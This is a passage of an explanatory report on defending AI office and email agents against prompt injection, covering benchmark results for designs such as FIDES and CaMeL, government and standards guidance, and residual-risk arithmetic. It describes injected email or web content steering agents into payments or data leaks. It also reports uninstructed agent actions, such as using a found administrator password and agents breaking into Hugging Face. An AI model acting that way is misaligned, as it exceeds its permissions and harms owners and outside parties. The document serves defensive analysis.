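The researchers highlight that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both had to obey the policies. A company that runs an unprotected agent would care more about the fall from 84% to 50%.

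Newer models would probably narrow the gap. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, because o1 was better at working with variables. Other failures had nothing to do with the model's skill. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. The sequence of actions depended on the data in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but in only 5% of office tasks. This supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' view that email assistants can mostly plan ahead, at least for tasks like those in AgentDojo.

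Hiding data can also lead an agent to act on too little information. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, which an outsider could have written, so the agent changed the password based on the amounts and dates alone. AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

FIDES was also expensive in the experiment with computer-operating agents. Over the same 17 tasks, it read 51.7 million tokens and cost $76.07, about 14 times as much as CaMeL.

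### What a zero leaves out

The researchers tested FIDES against a fixed list of attacks. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a filter, but it matters less here because no wording can change an email's label or make the software skip a policy. The result depends on choosing the right labels and policies. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That gave them a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. If it marks a field as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write there, the policies will let the attack through.

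The zero also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which a policy had blocked the action, the policies permitted it, or the attack only altered some text. They never claimed to prevent altered text, but that could include a false account number in the manager's morning summary.

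The formal guarantee, called *explicit secrecy*, covers data that flows directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to ask the roofer for a discount if the firm has less than £10,000 in the bank. A roofer who knows about this instruction can infer from the request that the balance is below £10,000, even if the message doesn't mention it. A stronger property, *non-interference*, would prevent this leak. Costa and colleagues decided against it because, once the agent had read something secret, it would in effect forbid any action that outsiders can see.

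### Policies that are too strict and too loose

Someone has to decide which addresses are trusted and which data may go where. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully mastered the permission settings on Amazon's cloud platform. He is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Experts have trouble with these policies too. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines the policy CaMeL used for AgentDojo's money-transfer tool. The policy allows a payment if the recipient's details came only from the user and the recipient may see everything in the request. If the user says "please pay the bill" and the account number is on the bill, the policy blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers, the agent may look up the price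 online. A false price on a web page could then raise the amount, even if the page contained no instructions, and the policy would allow the payment because it has no rule about where the amount came from.

If the policy also requires a trusted source for the amount, the agent can't pay any bill whose total appears only on the bill, as is the case for most. Strict tracking similarly made the agent much less useful in Choi and colleagues' tests. The building firm would do better to compare the invoice with the order the manager placed. The order provides a trusted figure to check against, but only for things she ordered in advance.

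### Plans that have to change

Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, accept that security should come from the system around the model, but they doubt that a general-purpose agent can keep to a plan it made before seeing any data. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address and returns an error. An agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request, while a useful one would read the new documentation and change the plan. Fixing a bug is even harder to plan, because each test result determines what to try next.

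A developer could write alternatives into the plan, but can't foresee every error. An attacker might also cause an error to make the agent switch to one of those alternatives.

These problems rarely show up in the published results. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so a design that never changes a plan can score well on the benchmark and still fail at ordinary work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tries to correct this by testing ten defences, including CaMeL, on less predictable tasks. The agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, for instance when a task involved requesting a one-time passcode by email. The experimenters told them to finish without asking, so the scores don't measure how the agents perform when they can consult a person, although several of these designs are meant to rely partly on a person's judgement.

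If plans can change, untrusted data can influence them, so the system has to distinguish reasonable changes from malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't always do this. For example, no simple rule can determine whether a new web address is the billing service's real replacement. They would let a language model make the decision, but it could only approve or reject the change. The model would receive a structured description of the proposed change, such as the old address, the new one and the user's task, but not the web page the change came from.

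They also suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignore all other text on the page, including any instructions a stranger had put there. It would still accept a false number in that cell.

This makes security depend partly on a model again, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. They give up on a complete guarantee and try to make easy attacks fail and successful ones difficult. An attacker who can't address the judging model directly has far fewer ways to influence it. But some of the attacker's text may survive in the structured description. If the proposed change is to install a program, the model may have to judge it only by a plausible name that the attacker chose. Xiang and colleagues discuss a malicious program of this kind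 and conclude that the decision may need a person or a company rule. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test the proposals.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give up general-purpose agents to keep strong guarantees, and Xiang and colleagues make the opposite choice. The building firm doesn't have to make the same choice for every task. Questions about unpaid invoices arrive every week and always need the same steps, so a fixed program can answer them using only the records of the supplier who asked. The assistant can leave anything unusual in the manager's inbox for her to handle, as she did before she had an assistant.

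## What official guidance asks, and when the remaining risk is acceptable

Choosing which emails an assistant may answer is a decision about risk, and several governments and standards bodies have published advice on such decisions. Like Dell, they mostly tell organisations to extend their existing security programmes, but they also list unsolved problems.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to ExecutiveGov, the order covers official communications and non-statutory documents. The new term doesn't mean that a system is unusually capable, so federal guidance on "SI" may apply to an ordinary chatbot. CAISI, the part of NIST that tested how easily attackers could hijack agents, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

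### The NCSC's four steps and the European standard

David C recommends four steps for reducing the risk from prompt injection:

1. Make developers aware of the weakness, and make sure the people responsible for the risk know that no product will remove it.
2. Design the system so that ordinary software, rather than the model, limits what it can do.
3. Make attacks harder, for example by marking outside text as data.
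4. Monitor the system by logging prompts, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

David C based the steps on TS 104 223, a specification that the European standards body ETSI published in April 2025. ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223, on the day his post appeared. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can generally choose whether to follow such a standard, unless a law or contract requires it.

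Under each principle, ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the requirements are familiar controls with AI added:

- Developers and operators shall give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of granting them.
- If they rely on human oversight to control a risk, they shall build and verify technical measures that make the oversight work. A permission prompt that people approve out of habit would be hard to defend under this rule.
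- Operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI.
- Developers shall record where they got public training data, because they will probably discover any poisoning after training, "if at all".

ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction but not in any numbered provision. The closest provision requires developers and operators to make sure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If "withstand" means no attack succeeds, nobody can currently meet this requirement with a language model that reads untrusted text.

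Other provisions suggest a looser reading. Operators may consider cost and their company's tolerance for risk when they choose controls. Developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the operators, who must then tell the users. ETSI also states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after organisations apply controls.

### Joint guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance it wrote with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", the same reasoning Lai and Spring used in 2023.

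The agencies also partly accept the argument from complexity. They write that agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems because a fault in one component can spread through the steps that follow. Like Schneier's principle, this is only a comparison between systems, and it doesn't establish that agents are too complex to secure.

One of their examples is an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. Its owner gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent is installed. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent using permissions it had.

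The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them unrestricted access. Organisations should give an agent little autonomy at first and more as they learn how it behaves. The people who design or run the system, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since an organisation may be able to simplify the task or drop it.

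The agencies recommend classifying actions by their likelihood, impact and reversibility, but they don't say exactly what counts as low risk. At the building firm, telling a supplier whether an invoice is due would probably qualify, but changing a supplier's bank details would not, because the firm might be unable to recover money sent to a thief.

One prerequisite in the appendix is that organisations include only components that the owner "fully understands", including any outside effects those components may have. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a strict reading would rule out every agent. A more practical reading is that the owner should know everything the agent can reach and change.

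The agencies admit that standards and security tools for agents are immature. They also write that the limits of current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until the standards, tools and tests improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes before efficiency.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

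NIST's main catalogue of security controls is Special Publication 800-53. An *overlay* is a set of controls from this catalogue that NIST or another organisation has adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST plans a series of AI overlays, numbered IR 8605, and in January 2026 released an outline of the introduction and the first volume.

NIST (2026) matches known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that a well-run organisation should already have, and adapts them to each use of AI. For example, the existing control on least privilege covers users and software processes, and the overlay explains how to apply it to models and the pipelines that supply them with data.

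NIST's outline summarises 11 sample controls. NIST proposed adding explanation to all of them and changing a setting in one, but it didn't propose rewording any requirement. This fits Gartner's view that most AI risks don't need new controls. However, the sample is for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. Agents may need larger changes, and NIST asked readers to suggest controls missing from the catalogue.

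NIST intended to release the first two drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. Agents come last in the planned order. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and its page still listed nothing newer than the January outline.

The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, is broader and less detailed. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with an initial public draft to follow. According to Mondaq, it applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three activities: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Each desired outcome has a priority from 1 to 3. Where AI raises no special issue, the draft states that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

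NIST has also started work on how agents identify themselves to other systems. In an earlier post, NIST said that many of the difficulties were the same ones that had "plagued identity management systems for decades". On 27 October 2026, three NIST staff and a colleague from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published ten principles, or "tenets". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them:

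- Each agent has its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and easy to cancel.
- A person becomes involved when the stakes rise.
- Separate software decides what the agent may do, whatever the agent decides to try.
- The system records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

At the building firm, the assistant would have its own account instead of using the manager's password. The firm could then tell its actions from hers and cancel its access without locking her out.

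The tenets depend on one another. To prevent a confused deputy attack, for example, the system needs to identify whom the agent is acting for, limit the agent's permissions and apply fixed rules to each request. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every tenet. It plans to build demonstrations with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

### Attacks and uninstructed actions

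On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating highly capable agents. The joint guidance of May came earlier, although National Law Review calls the October practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The October practices are narrower than the May guidance and are mainly for companies that develop such agents.

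The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

Suppose an injected instruction in a supplier's email makes the assistant send out the payroll file. The agencies would treat this action as instructed, because an attacker directed it. Now suppose the manager asks for a file that the assistant isn't allowed to open, and the assistant finds an administrator's password and uses it. Nobody told it to do that, so the problem comes from the system itself, and this would be a control incident if the agencies considered it significant.

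The two kinds can overlap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the event was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face.

Attacks and control incidents call for different responses. After an attack, investigators look for the hostile text and whoever wrote it. After a control incident, there may be no attacker to find, so the agencies recommend pausing similar agents and checking whether they have done the same thing. If the incident happened during training, developers should also avoid repairs that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Investigators may not know at first which kind of incident they have.

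The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit mistakes in the developers' controls. They recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and placing *canaries*, decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches them. After an incident, developers can replay the agent's actions to check whether the improved controls would have caught them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

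A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the practices in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true number is over 80. About half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating the agents, so the practices weren't written for them.

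Under the practices, developers should notify affected organisations and share timelines with them, but there is no advice on what those organisations should do. Late notification can be a serious problem. OpenAI told the Australian government about one breach 84 days after it happened, according to the Mitiga executive, and many organisations delete logs after 90 days. With that delay, such an organisation would have six days to save its oldest evidence.

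He also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection attacks, and that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. The definition is reasonable for a document about uninstructed behaviour, but a company that uses agents needs guidance that covers both uninstructed behaviour and prompt injection.

MeriTalk reports that NIST will update its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, with one part on attacks against AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadlines. Its report on a May 2026 workshop warns that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

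ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists some of the workshop's reasons. Ordinary monitoring may miss a prompt injection. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can still act through other services. Investigators may fail to reproduce an incident because the same model can respond differently to similar inputs. A separate NIST report (2026) on monitoring AI systems after release found repeated calls for more guidance.

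### "Manageable" as a decision about residual risk

None of these bodies sets a level of risk that every organisation should accept. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper behind the identity tenets, leaves each organisation to assess the threat, its own weaknesses, the likelihood of a compromise and the harm it would cause.

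A risk is therefore manageable if the organisation can estimate what will remain after applying its controls, and the people responsible for it have good reason to accept what remains. The same attack may be manageable for one company and not for another.

Suppose an assistant reads all the email at a company much larger than the building firm. The figures are invented. The company receives 100,000 emails a month, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious, and 1% of the malicious emails succeed:

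100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 = 0.1 successes a month

That is one success every ten months on average. If each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is:

0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000 a month

The company then restricts the assistant's permissions so that a success costs only $5,000:

0.1 × $5,000 = $500 a month

The attacks still succeed as often as before. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 70% (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). A better filter or model would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.01% to reduce expected loss by the same amount.

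The company can compare these losses with what the assistant is worth. If the assistant saves $10,000 of staff time a month and the restrictions cost $2,000 to maintain, the unrestricted version loses money, while the restricted version leaves the company about $7,500 a month better off.

### Where the estimate fails

The calculation depends on inputs that the company would mostly have to guess. The company can't count malicious emails that nobody detected. Its estimate of how often attacks succeed might come from a test with fixed attacks, and adaptive attackers can succeed much more often.

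| Assumption | Successes a month | Average loss per success | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the damage | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Damage limited | 0.1 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Damage limited, but half of the malicious emails succeed | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Damage limited, but the limit fails in 1 success out of 100 | 0.1 | $9,950 | $995 |

In the last row, a limit that works 99% of the time leaves almost twice the expected loss of a perfect one, because one failure causes as much loss as a hundred contained attacks.

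Averages are even less useful for rare disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance each month of losing $500 million has an expected cost of $50,000 a month, the same as the company's unrestricted assistant. But a company that could absorb an occasional loss of $500,000 might not survive one of $500 million. An insurer can spread such losses across thousands of customers, as long as the customers don't all suffer them at once. But if they use the same model, one new attack could work on many of them.

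A good record provides little reassurance about rare events. If a company has gone three years without an incident, the chance of one could still be as high as about 8% a month (at 95% confidence, assuming the chance stays constant and the company would notice every incident). To show that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 months, the company would need many centuries of records without one.

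The estimate also leaves out losses that the company doesn't pay for, so an owner who accepts a residual risk may be accepting it for other people. A leaked medical record might cost a clinic a modest fine but harm the patient for years. The organisations that agents broke into during other companies' tests never agreed to the risk.

### When to decline a use

David C suggests a test that doesn't require estimating a probability. If a model's output controls any tools, the organisation should imagine giving an attacker direct access to them. If it couldn't tolerate the worst result, it needs to restrict the tools further. If the restricted tools can't do the work, he advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

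The building firm's assistant passes this test for routine questions about invoices, if each supplier can see only its own records. An attacker with the assistant's access could send some misleading messages, which the firm could correct. The assistant would fail the test if it could also make payments. The firm might add a limit of £200 a day, or let the assistant prepare payments for the manager to check against her own records. If neither worked, the firm should not let the assistant handle payments.

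Expected loss is still useful for tasks that pass. It can show that an assistant isn't worth its cost, or which control would save the most money. But an organisation shouldn't accept a task whose worst outcome it or its customers couldn't bear just because the estimated probability is low, since the probability is usually the least reliable number in the calculation.

David C's test is less restrictive than the joint guidance on agents, which the NCSC helped to write. Under that guidance, an agent shouldn't handle sensitive information at all. Many useful assistants would break this rule, including one that reads a manager's whole inbox. The rule is sensible for a company that can't tell whether its controls work, but a company with strong evidence about a narrow system could reasonably accept more risk.

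### Who can carry out the controls

Eykholt and colleagues, who ran the IBM tests, argue that securing agents takes more expertise than typical developers and users have. For example, few office managers could carry out two of the many measures that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend in their official guidance. One is to have agents provide cryptographic proof that they are running unmodified code. The other is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering for finding failures caused by interactions between people and components.

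The NIST overlays also start from a high baseline, since they assume that an organisation already has a risk management process and a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would cause serious harm. This is realistic for a federal agency or a bank, but a small building firm that followed only the AI overlay would miss most of the controls that the overlay assumes are in place.

ETSI tries to close the gap by dividing the work. Companies must train staff in AI security according to their roles, and give developers specific training in secure design. Developers must test systems before release, share security information and support operators' own tests. ETSI also recommends using independent testers whose skills match the system. These measures would help the building firm if its supplier followed them, but the firm would still have to decide whether the supplier's evidence is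 good enough.

The firm can make some of the important choices without specialist help. The manager knows that the payroll file is sensitive and that a mistaken payment is hard to reverse, so she can ask for an assistant that can't open the file or make payments. She probably can't check that the software blocks every route to both. If nobody independent has checked, she should choose the assistant's tasks on the assumption that the limits might fail.
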